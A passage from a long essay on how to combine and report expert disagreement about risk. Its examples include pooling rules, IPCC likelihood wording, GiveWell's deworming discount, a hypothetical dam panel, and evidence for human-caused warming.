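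The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments shows how much an error in Halstead's analysis could matter. If there is a 1-in-10 chance that the analysis missed something important, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 9,000, roughly 11 times his best guess. Climate change might still rank below the other risks on his list. But Halstead said he had largely taken the size of those risks as given, following Toby Ord and others, so his ranking compares a risk he studied at great length with several he did not. The estimates for those other risks could also be too high or too low.

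Another reader objected that the economic models he relied on stop at 2100, even though longtermists care about the much more distant future. Someone else replied that if the world economy keeps growing by 3% a year, it will be about ten times as large by then and could afford to remove carbon from the air on a huge scale. That reply depends on continued growth, which the people most worried about cascading disasters doubt.

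Experts reviewed parts of the report, but Halstead decided when to publish it. One of the climate scientists among them later said he could give an informed opinion on some of the physical science, which he thought the report captured well, but could not vouch for the rest as an expert.

### Combining ten experts

A funder who wants to compare risks in a single calculation needs one probability for each of them, even when experts disagree. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a disaster will kill a million people next year. Nine say 0.1% and one says 20%. The funder could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. For the last of these, she converts each probability $p_i$ into odds $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$, calculates

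$$o = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_{10})^{1/10},$$

and converts the result back into a probability.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.09% | 20,900 |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.17% | about 1,700 |
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If the same money could save 5,000 lives elsewhere, she should spend it on preventing the disaster only if she uses the mean.

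The mean is right if the funder thinks one of the ten experts has the correct probability and has no idea which. It also makes her estimate of expected deaths equal to the average of the experts' own estimates. But the tenth expert supplies 2 of the 2.09 percentage points, so any expert who knows she will use the mean can raise it by exaggerating. The result also depends on whether she averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns of a test result that is ten times as probable if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. If the experts update first and she then averages their answers, she gets 8%. If she averages first and then updates, she gets about 18%.

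Exaggeration hardly affects the median, since the tenth expert could say 99% without changing it. For the same reason, her estimate has no effect even if she is right. The median would still be 0.1% if four of the ten experts said 20%, but it would jump to 20% if six did.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling. It also treats the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as large, which suits rare risks. But it gives too much influence to anyone who is extremely confident that nothing will happen. If nine experts said 20% and the tenth said one in a trillion, the pooled probability would be 1.8%, and if the tenth said zero, it would be zero.

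Howard and Sylvan used the median of the economists' estimates instead of the mean, which reduced the estimated loss in 2075 by about $21 trillion a year. They argue that the mean is generally better for combining forecasts, but that the median may reflect a consensus better when answers are very skewed or express beliefs more than forecasts. Neither the median nor the mean is really an expected loss here, because Howard and Sylvan asked each economist for a middle estimate. If most of the economists thought damage could be much further above their middle estimate than below it, as most of the experts in Nordhaus's survey did, their expected losses would be higher than the numbers they gave.

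All three rules also treat each expert's opinion as separate, so nine experts who trained under the same professor count nine times. Some researchers cited by Roughgarden and Schneider argue against pooling estimates when experts belong to rival schools of thought, because the combined figure may describe a view that nobody holds.

Before choosing a rule, the funder should ask the tenth expert why she said 20%. She may have seen test results that the other nine have not, in which case they should probably revise their estimates. Or she may have misread the question and answered for the next two centuries instead of next year. A yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to about 18% over 200 years, so in that case her estimate would nearly match theirs.

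## How evaluators should report expert disagreement

The funder saw all ten answers, and could not otherwise have asked the tenth expert why she said 20%. Most outsiders see only what an evaluator decides to publish. An evaluator is a panel, agency or funder that assesses a risk for others to act on. Evaluators can publish disagreement in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

### Graded words at the IPCC

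The IPCC asks its authors to grade evidence and agreement separately. Under the rules set out by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, evidence is limited, medium or robust, and agreement is low, medium or high. Authors combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which readers should not treat as a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, they may express it in fixed terms:

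| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Grading agreement and evidence separately helps when experts agree on the basis of very little evidence. In March 2020 the WHO labelled its claim about droplets "FACT". It would have been much more informative to report that agreement among infection-control specialists was high but the evidence was limited.

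Readers can learn little from the grades about the people who disagree. "Medium agreement" could describe ten scientists with slightly different estimates or two camps with incompatible theories. The probability terms are also so broad that an author who thinks something 70% probable and another who thinks it 99% probable could both sign "likely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, note that such wording helps authors bridge their disagreements. It can also easily mask those disagreements.

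A "likely" range from the IPCC, such as its sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres, also allows up to about a one-in-three chance that the outcome will fall outside it. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the extremes as well.

Readers often misunderstand probability terms such as "very likely". Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open a table defining the terms, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

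Access to the table helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, which is still high. Some of the "unlikely" sentences contained double negatives, so the volunteers may have struggled with the grammar as well as the vocabulary.

The pattern also appears in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They would therefore tend to underestimate a danger the IPCC called very likely and overestimate one it called very unlikely. According to Fordham University, printing numbers beside the most extreme terms doubled the rate of correct interpretations.

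Budescu recommends always printing the numbers and changing the boundaries to match how people ordinarily use the words. Boundaries based on American usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But if the IPCC moved its boundaries, "very likely" would mean different things in old and new reports. Printing the numbers avoids this problem and also lets authors give a narrower range when they know more, for example "likely (65–75%)".

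According to *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. For example, Future Earth's *Medium confusion* describes a reader who could not tell which claims in a paragraph the closing phrase "medium confidence" applied to.

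### One distribution per expert

In another form of expert elicitation, evaluators collect probabilities or ranges from each expert, as in Cooke's method, but publish all the answers without combining them. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions often vary more than official risk assessments suggest.

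In a 2014 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Granger Morgan, an engineer who had conducted elicitations for decades, advised against combining the answers of experts who hold different models of how the world works. An evaluator should instead analyse the decision separately under each expert's view and see whether the best choice changes. If it doesn't, nobody needs to settle the disagreement before acting.

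In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published the judgements of 16 American climate scientists on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. One expected well under 1°C and was very sure of it, while the others gave much higher estimates with wide ranges. Averaging all 16 would have lowered the estimate slightly and hidden that one scientist thought the climate worked differently. If he were right, cutting emissions would be much less urgent, so a minister should want somebody to test his theory.

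Morgan's advice allows evaluators to pool experts' answers when the experts share a model and disagree only about its inputs. If they don't share a model, a funder who needs a single number can still pool their answers for her own calculation, provided she publishes the separate answers beside the result.

The way an evaluator collects experts' answers affects what they report. The experts in the flame-retardant study wanted an "I don't know" option, because "very low confidence" could mean either that the expert lacked the relevant training or that nobody knew the answer. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that experts write down their views before meeting, since groups tend to converge and become overconfident. But discussion can also make people less sure of themselves, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* found in a study of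 New Zealand bays. Recording answers before and after the discussion would show how they changed.

Little research exists to guide many of these choices. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence for recommending almost any method. That is a good reason to publish the questions and procedure, but a weaker reason to avoid elicitation, which *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. Elicitation can also be quick, since someone could have collected the 1976 swine flu committee's private probabilities in an afternoon.

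### GiveWell's discount for deworming

Evaluators who recommend how to spend money often have to take a position on a dispute. GiveWell, which looks for charities that do unusually large amounts of good per dollar, had to do this with deworming, the mass treatment of children with cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (GiveWell, 2016) explains why GiveWell recommended four deworming charities despite two systematic reviews, by Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration.

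The dispute over deworming is mainly between economists and medical researchers. The economists Michael Kremer and Ted Miguel studied a deworming programme in Kenya in the late 1990s and found large gains in school attendance. Later surveys suggested that the treated children also earned more as adults. But Cochrane's reviewers considered 45 trials and found surprisingly few health benefits, and a trial with about a million Indian children found little effect on health. The Center for Global Development criticised media outlets for reporting that the evidence for deworming had been "debunked".

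GiveWell calculated its own estimate of the effect on income. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains that the Kenyan surveys together suggest a gain of 0.109 in the logarithm of income, or roughly 11%. GiveWell would have expected about 1% without this evidence. It therefore counts only 13% of the measured effect:

$$0.109 \times 0.13 \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4% more income for 40 years. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) gives three reasons for such a large discount: there is little good evidence, nobody is sure how deworming would raise incomes, and the measured effect is surprisingly big.

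In 2023 GiveWell lowered its estimate by another 10% after the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the benefits might fade. The measured gain in earnings had fallen from about 26% ten years after treatment to 4% after twenty. GiveWell thought the drop could be noise, so it gave equal weight to a model in which the effect fades and one in which it stays constant.

Readers can replace any of these numbers with their own. GiveWell had estimated that deworming in parts of Nigeria does 11 to 15 times as much good as giving people the same amount in cash. Someone who found Cochrane more persuasive might count only 5% of the measured income gain. If nearly all the benefit comes from income, the estimate would then fall to about 4 to 6 times, below the 10 times that GiveWell normally requires. SoGive, another group of evaluators, challenged a different assumption in *Economic losers*. It argued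 that dewormed workers might gain partly at the expense of others competing for the same jobs, and arrived at 6 to 10 times.

But the 1.4% does not show what either side of the dispute believes. It could mean a small gain that is almost certain, or a 13% chance of the full gain and an 87% chance of nothing. A donor who cares only about the average can ignore the difference, but someone who wants to know whether deworming probably works can't. Kaplan, a GiveWell communications associate, gives a useful plain summary: in some places, deworming is among the most cost-effective programmes GiveWell knows of, but GiveWell is less certain about it than about its top charities.

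A published range can also leave out the main dispute. *Lookback* (2025) estimated that GiveWell's past grants for deworming in India did 8 times as much good as its benchmark, with a range of 2 to 16 times. It varied the assumptions about how many children would have received pills without the grants, but did not revisit the effect on lifetime income. Someone who doubts the Kenyan result on income should therefore use a wider range.

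In May 2025 GiveWell decided to reduce its support for deworming over time. GiveWell (2025) explained that the grants were fairly small and took up a lot of staff time, and that it wasn't confident in the value of continuing once years of treatment had made worms less common. In Kenya, the share of children infected with intestinal worms had fallen from about 32% to 6%. These reasons don't mean that Cochrane's reviewers had won the argument, though a donor who heard only that GiveWell was leaving deworming might easily think so.

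### Describing the range without a number

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes the range of views on whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems, from those who find this implausible to those who consider it a serious danger, without giving a single probability. It also explains that they disagree about what future systems will be able to do and how they will behave.

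Describing the range of expert views instead of giving a single figure avoids suggesting a precision that nobody has. A single figure would also probably circulate without its caveats, much as the forecast of a million American flu deaths did inside the government in 1976. But readers who are told only that "some experts" hold each view don't know how many do. Suppose 95 experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and 5 put it at 20%. Their average is about 1.1%. If the numbers of experts are reversed, the average is 19%, but the same description would fit both groups.

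### Minority views and false balance

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for confident conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The forecast depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond, but the office gave no range. Manski argues that governments which admit their uncertainty can plan for it, for instance by trying several policies and learning from the results.

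*Should We Aim for Consensus?* (John Beatty and Alfred Moore, 2010) argues that lasting disagreement can help outsiders decide whether to trust a panel. If members of a lasting minority accept the majority's view as the panel's position and say that their colleagues took their objections seriously, outsiders have some evidence that the discussion was fair. A unanimous report doesn't provide this evidence, because readers can't tell whether anyone objected.

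Publishing minority views can also mislead people. According to The Journalist's Resource, many news outlets for years presented climate change as a two-sided story, often giving equal space to people who denied that humans were causing it. A company that can't persuade a panel could try to get one sympathetic scientist appointed to it and then quote that person's minority statement for decades.

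Readers may also lose trust in the panel as a whole. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column by a risk communication consultant, describes a study of how people explain disputes between experts. People with little education tended to blame incompetence, and those who felt better informed usually blamed bias. Only the most educated and cognitively able participants attributed the disputes mainly to the difficulty of the questions.

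Evaluators can reduce these problems by reporting how many experts hold each view. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody and a colleague tested this by giving 759 people different versions of an invented news story about drug residues polluting the environment. People who read how expert opinion was divided became more certain about what scientists believed, which made them more certain of their own opinion. However, more certainty helps only when the majority is right. In 1980, when most experts wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on acid, a similar story would have made readers more confident in that explanation.

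An evaluator who reports disagreement on an expert panel should say how the panel was chosen and, where a survey exists, how common each view is in the field. If 10 of a field's 1,000 researchers reject a claim and the organisers deliberately put one of them on a panel of ten, a view held by 1% of the field is held by 10% of the panel.

A minority statement is much more useful if it identifies the claim or step in the argument that the dissenting members reject, because others can then check the objection, whoever funded it. A panel doesn't have to give space in its report to a member who offers only a general complaint about uncertainty, though it should still count that member's vote. This approach makes manufactured dissent less effective without the panel having to guess anyone's motives.

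### A model report on the dam

Suppose the minister appoints a panel of ten, including Ames and Brandt, to assess the dam. She also wants to know whether to spend the money on the repair or on the vaccination programme that would save 500 lives. The report could begin with what the members agree on:

> All ten members think the dam has at least a 90% chance of failing within 30 years unless the government repairs it. They disagree on how likely the failure is to be a burst.

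If the experts give a probability and a date, the minister knows what they all accept. She wouldn't know this if they used flexible terms, as the Cairo delegates did.

> The ministry invited 14 people. Four declined, two for lack of time, one on legal advice and one who thought nobody should estimate the risk before drilling into the dam. The ten members are six engineers, three geologists and a hydrologist. The ministry chose them to include both sides of a known dispute, so the number on each side may not reflect opinion in the profession.

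A list of the experts consulted would have shown readers that the 1970 study of airborne lead left out Patterson, and that the WHO's advisers in 2020 included few aerosol physicists. The list should also name experts who declined to take part, because a panel can look united if everyone who disagreed stayed away.

The report then gives every member's estimate:

| View of the dam's clay core | Chance that the failure will be a burst | Expected deaths |
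|---|---|---|
| Intact (six members) | 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% | 60 to 310 |
| Water is wearing a channel through it (four members) | 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% | 1,010 to 10,010 |

> All ten members took the figure of 100,000 deaths in a burst from the same flood study. None of them checked it.

The geneticists of 1956 left out this kind of information when they recommended a radiation dose. For the dam, the mean estimate of about 1.7% favours the repair and the median of 0.25% favours the vaccines, so a panel that published only one of them would in effect choose for the minister. She learns from the note about the flood study that ten signatures provide no more evidence about the death toll than one.

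> The members disagree mainly about a damp patch at the foot of the dam. Six think it is rainwater, and four think it is water leaking through the core.

A minister who knows why experts disagree knows what to investigate. If the infection-control specialists and aerosol scientists of 2020 had each written down what the other side would have to be wrong about for their own view to be right, they would probably have noticed sooner that they meant different things by "airborne".

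> Six members recommend repairing the dam before funding the vaccines. Two of them expect only about 110 deaths but think a government that built a dam has a special duty to the people living below it. The others give every life equal weight. The members have no special expertise on this question.

Counting recommendations gives a 6–4 majority for the repair, while the estimates alone would give 6–4 for the vaccines. A newspaper could truthfully report that most experts wanted the repair, and its readers would wrongly conclude that most thought a burst fairly likely. The economists in Howard and Sylvan's survey who called for drastic action also combined estimates of climate damage with opinions about how much that damage matters.

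> Ames's employer has bid for the repair contract. The member who gave the lowest estimate advises the water company, which would lose income while the reservoir was empty.

Without these two members, five would still think the core is intact and three would still suspect a channel, so the two members' interests don't explain the disagreement. The minister can check this only because the report links each interest to an estimate. Readers of Wakefield's 1998 study couldn't make a similar check because he hadn't disclosed the money from lawyers.

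Drilling eight boreholes would take three months and cost 1% as much as the repair. If they reveal a channel, all ten members will put the chance of a burst at 1% or more. If they don't, nine will put it at 0.3% or less. The tenth will stay at 2%, because a narrow channel could run between the holes.

Russell Alexander failed to get the members of the swine flu committee to commit in advance to what would change their minds. Members who have written this down will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

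The minister can now estimate what drilling is worth. Suppose she treats the members' split as a 40% chance that there is a channel, and assumes that drilling would find it. The average of each group's estimates gives about 4,010 expected deaths with a channel and 150 without one. Repairing the dam immediately would save about 1,690 lives in expectation. If she drills first, she can repair the dam if there is a channel and buy vaccines if there isn't, which would save

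$$0.4 \times 4{,}010 + 0.6 \times 500 \approx 1{,}900.$$

Drilling would therefore save about 200 more lives, while the same money spent on vaccines would save about 5. If she had seen only the panel's average, she would have started the repair.

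## Climate science judged by these tests

The claim to be judged here is that human emissions have caused most of the warming since about 1950. The tests work only on a claim this exact, because "climate change is real" can mean anything from a trend in thermometer readings to a coming catastrophe. They also have to be indirect. The minister's panel could drill into the dam to find out which engineers were right, but nobody can rerun the twentieth century without coal and oil.

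### Counting papers

In 2004 Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. She found them by searching for "global climate change", though her essay gave the search term as "climate change" until Science corrected it in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). She counted papers about the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, as accepting that humans are changing the climate.

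John Cook and colleagues were stricter in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from Cook's website, Skeptical Science, read 11,944 abstracts without seeing the authors' names. Two people rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from explicitly stating that humans are the main cause of warming to explicitly stating that they cause less than half of it. The two raters at first disagreed on a third of the abstracts. After discussion they still disagreed on 16% of the abstracts, and a third person decided those.

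Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied the same scale to a random sample from 88,125 later papers. After they removed irrelevant papers, 2,718 remained.

| Study | Abstracts | Accept human influence | No position | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 | 32.6% | 66.4% | 0.7% |
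| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 31.1% | 68.8% | 0.15% |

Cook's figure of 97% leaves out papers that take no position, while Lynas's headline figure of more than 99% counts them as agreeing. Skeptical Science had criticised an earlier count by James Powell for making similar assumptions about such papers. Without those papers, Lynas's figure is still 99.5%.

The middle columns depend heavily on the coding rules. When Cook's team rated 894 papers that matched Oreskes's search term and years, only 28% accepted human influence. The last column is much more stable. Cook's team found no rejections among those 894 papers, and Oreskes had found none among her 928.

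Counting abstracts measures acceptance of a claim, which is weaker than considered belief. A biologist who writes that warming threatens a species of frog may never have examined why the planet is warming. In Miller's terms, she accepts an explanation without necessarily having formed a belief about it. A thousand such papers provide little more evidence about the cause than the few studies they rely on.

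Most of the abstracts also make a weaker claim than the one at issue. Hobbs (2015), writing on Judith Curry's blog, fairly complained that Cook's team had published only a combined total for papers saying that humans are the main cause and papers saying that they contribute. Econlib passed on a reader's count of only 64 abstracts, out of 11,944, that explicitly call humans the main cause. *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2013) puts the share at 0.3%.

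But the 0.3% is misleading too, because it counts abstracts that didn't give a human share of the warming as disagreeing. Among the abstracts in Lynas's sample that gave a share, 19 said humans were the main cause and one said they caused less than half. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers. According to Skeptical Science, 237 of those papers took a position on how much of the warming humans had caused, and 96% of them said most of it. Only 14% of the authors Cook's team contacted replied, so this sample may not be typical.

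The economist Richard Tol criticized Cook's sampling and data quality in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*. But he has written that he has very little reason to doubt the consensus itself.

### Asking the scientists

Surveys can ask scientists the exact question. Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues (2014), in *FAQ for the article "Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming"*, describe a survey that 1,868 of about 6,550 invited people answered. Around 85% agreed that greenhouse gases were the largest contributor to recent warming, or tied for largest, as did 90% of those with more than ten publications. The organisers had deliberately invited people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science. PBL (2015), the Dutch agency behind the survey, reports that these people made up almost 5% of respondents, so they account for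 at most about a third of the disagreement.

*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed geoscientists and checked which of them had published on climate change. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. The claim therefore passes Vickers's 95% threshold if only climate experts count as the relevant community, but not if everyone in the Dutch survey does.

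Agreement rises with expertise in both surveys, which could be because studying the climate persuades people or because doubters avoid the field or leave it. The findings of people who had reasons to reach the opposite conclusion are therefore useful. Between 1977 and 2003, scientists at Exxon projected future warming for their employer, and a 2023 study co-written by Oreskes found that 63–83% of their projections were accurate. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature record and set up a project to check it, partly funded by a foundation of the oil businessman Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

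### Evidence that could have gone the other way

Several kinds of measurement could have shown that something else was warming the planet:

| Measurement | What would have counted against the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon isotopes in the air | A steady or rising share of carbon-13, if the extra carbon dioxide came from volcanoes or the sea | The share has fallen, because fossil fuels contain less carbon-13 than air does |
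| Heat escaping to space | No change at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs | Less heat escapes at those wavelengths than in 1970 |
| Temperature of the stratosphere | Warming at every height, if the sun were responsible | The stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | A substantial increase | No upward trend since satellite measurements began in 1978 |
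| Heat in the oceans | A loss, if the sea were warming the air by releasing stored heat | A large gain |

The stratosphere is an especially good test because Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that more carbon dioxide would cool it. Ozone loss has also cooled the lower stratosphere, so the clearest evidence comes from higher up.

These measurements come from different instruments and would not all go wrong for the same reason. If the warming were mostly natural, and each of the five independently had a one-in-three chance of turning out this way, all five would do so only once in 243 times. The real chances are unknown, and the tests overlap a little, since the sunlight and stratosphere measurements both help show whether the sun is responsible. But a critic would still need a natural cause that fits all five, or separate explanations for several of them.

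The measurements show that greenhouse gases are trapping heat and that the obvious rival explanations fail, but they alone don't establish how much of the warming humans caused. To estimate that share, researchers use climate models to calculate the effect each influence would have had, then compare the results with the observed pattern. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that humans had caused about 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Thermometers showed a rise of 1.06°C, so even the bottom of that range is well over half of the measured warming.

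### Seventeen old projections

An outsider who distrusts climate models can check their past projections against the temperatures that followed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later temperatures, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

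A model can get the physics right and still miss the temperature because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that some old models assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, when the actual figure was about 414. Hausfather's team therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given push. The push is called forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre. They calculated

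$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled.

Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square meter of extra forcing, but the actual forcing was only 0.8 watts per square meter and the world warmed by 0.4°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in the model and the world, equivalent to 1.85°C for a doubling of CO2. By this ratio, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

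The middle scenario in James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because he expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that also damage ozone than there turned out to be. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 still leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty but suggests that his model was somewhat too sensitive.

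A correction like this is harder to use as an excuse for any failure because scientists can estimate past forcing largely without using the temperature record. The correction also counted against one model, J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which matched the observed temperatures but failed once Hausfather's team took forcing into account. Mitchell had assumed that the air responds instantly, without the delay from slowly warming oceans, and had left out every gas except carbon dioxide, two errors that roughly cancelled.

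The 17 projections are not independent tests, because three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and all of them rely on much the same physics. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, mostly because of particle pollution, and this uncertainty makes it easier for a model to count as consistent with observations. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the evaluation, works at the NASA institute where Hansen made his projections, though the team published its code so that others could check the results.

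A prediction of no warming would still have been much less accurate. On a scale where that prediction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the projections averaged 0.69. Scientists made the earliest of them when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

### The heat since 2023

The comparison stops in 2017, and the years since have been hot. The World Meteorological Organization put 2023 at about 1.45°C above the late nineteenth century, 2024 at 1.55°C and 2025 at 1.44°C. These temperatures make it harder to argue that the models have greatly exaggerated the warming.

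But 2023 was also about 0.2°C warmer than Schmidt and other forecasters had expected, as much as the planet normally warms in a decade. A natural warming of the tropical Pacific, known as El Niño, explains part of the jump. Cleaner ship fuel since 2020 has reduced the pollution that reflects sunlight, and low clouds have also thinned. If the clouds thinned mainly because of the warming, the climate may be more sensitive than most scientists think, but there is less reason to think so if the cleaner fuel thinned them. Neither explanation makes the long-term warming natural, and three years are too few to choose between them.

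### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 mainstream climate science faced its best-organised criticism for years, when Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, chose five prominent critics to review the subject. John Christy and Roy Spencer produce a satellite temperature record, Judith Curry is a climatologist, and Steven Koonin is a physicist who was once BP's chief scientist. The fifth, the economist Ross McKitrick, had criticised Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures. The five wrote most of their report in about two months, without public meetings, and the Energy Department published it on 29 July. Wright said he had no control over their conclusions.

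The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but suggested that the sun and natural variation may have contributed more than the IPCC thinks. Its other main claims were:

- extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow
- many models exaggerate warming
- most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase
- warming will probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and drastic emission cuts could do more harm than good
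- American cuts would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate

The five authors' agreement was almost no evidence for these claims, because Wright had picked people who already held similar views. Their arguments could still be right, and others could check them.

The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply by more than 85 experts, which ran to over 400 pages and appeared on 2 September. The experts accused the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting the literature. Hausfather made a similar complaint because the group had used a graph from his paper's supplement showing that old models overestimated future carbon dioxide, but had not reported the paper's main finding that the models had predicted warming well. Anyone can check that finding in the paper's abstract.

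The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment two weeks later. They asked whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, and concluded that the evidence for this was beyond scientific dispute. They did not go through the group's report point by point.

Climate scientists would probably have defended themselves quickly whether they were right or wrong, so an outsider can learn little from the speed of these replies and more from the specific errors they identified. Longino's norms also require a community to answer its critics, which the working group did less well than the field. Wright dissolved the group on 3 September, the day after public comments closed, so it never answered the comments as an official panel. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced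 and open.

### The legal dispute

On the day the report appeared, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in a proposal to withdraw the "endangerment finding", its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. American limits on car emissions depended on that finding. The EPA repealed the finding and the limits on 12 February 2026, but the final rule relied on legal arguments rather than challenging the science, according to Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*.

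The EPA's main argument for repealing its 2009 endangerment finding is that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate cars to address global climate change. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two sets of lawsuits, one by 17 health and environmental organisations and another by a coalition that includes 24 states. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a lawyer who once drafted a brief making the same argument calls the EPA's case weak because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2007.

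The case has moved slowly. Menton, who supports the repeal, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that in April the appeals court set deadlines only for preliminary motions. Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes mainstream climate science, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main written arguments. The judges may decide only what the Clean Air Act allows. If so, a victory for the EPA would not be evidence that greenhouse gases are harmless.

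### What the critics get right

Several of the working group's points have a sound basis. Carbon dioxide helps many plants grow. Some recent models overestimate the rate of warming, so the IPCC gave them less weight in 2021. The IPCC also has low confidence in long-term trends for several kinds of extreme weather. Critics have good reason to distrust some studies of climate impacts, such as those that present a very high emissions scenario as the expected future, or Kotz and his colleagues' retracted estimate of economic damage. Vladimir_M's strongest doubts in 2011 were about research of this kind.

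Journals may encourage such work. In 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown said he had left other causes of wildfires out of a paper in *Nature* because a simple story about warming was easier to publish. *Nature*'s editor replied that the reviewers had asked about those other causes. If Brown is right about the incentives, the published literature exaggerates how much of the damage comes from warming.

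Dissenters have also faced pressure. In a 2004 email that hackers later released, the climate scientist Phil Jones promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". McKitrick had co-written one of them. The IPCC cited both papers, but a young researcher who read that email might reasonably not have voiced her doubts.

Such pressure would have to be enormous to explain the counts of abstracts. If journals had rejected nine out of every ten sceptical papers, Lynas's sample would have contained about 40 of them without those rejections, and about 98.5% of the papers would still not have been sceptical. This calculation misses papers that nobody dared to write, but pressure on authors could not have caused the stratosphere to cool or the oceans to warm.

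### Beyond the cause

The consensus on the cause of the warming passes nearly every test, and counts of paper abstracts are its weakest support. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, is a harder question. In 1979 an American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C. The working group preferred an estimate of about 1.8–2.7°C.

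Even the lowest of the group's figures would leave humans responsible for most of the warming. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 to 425 parts per million, so if $S$ is the sensitivity, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is

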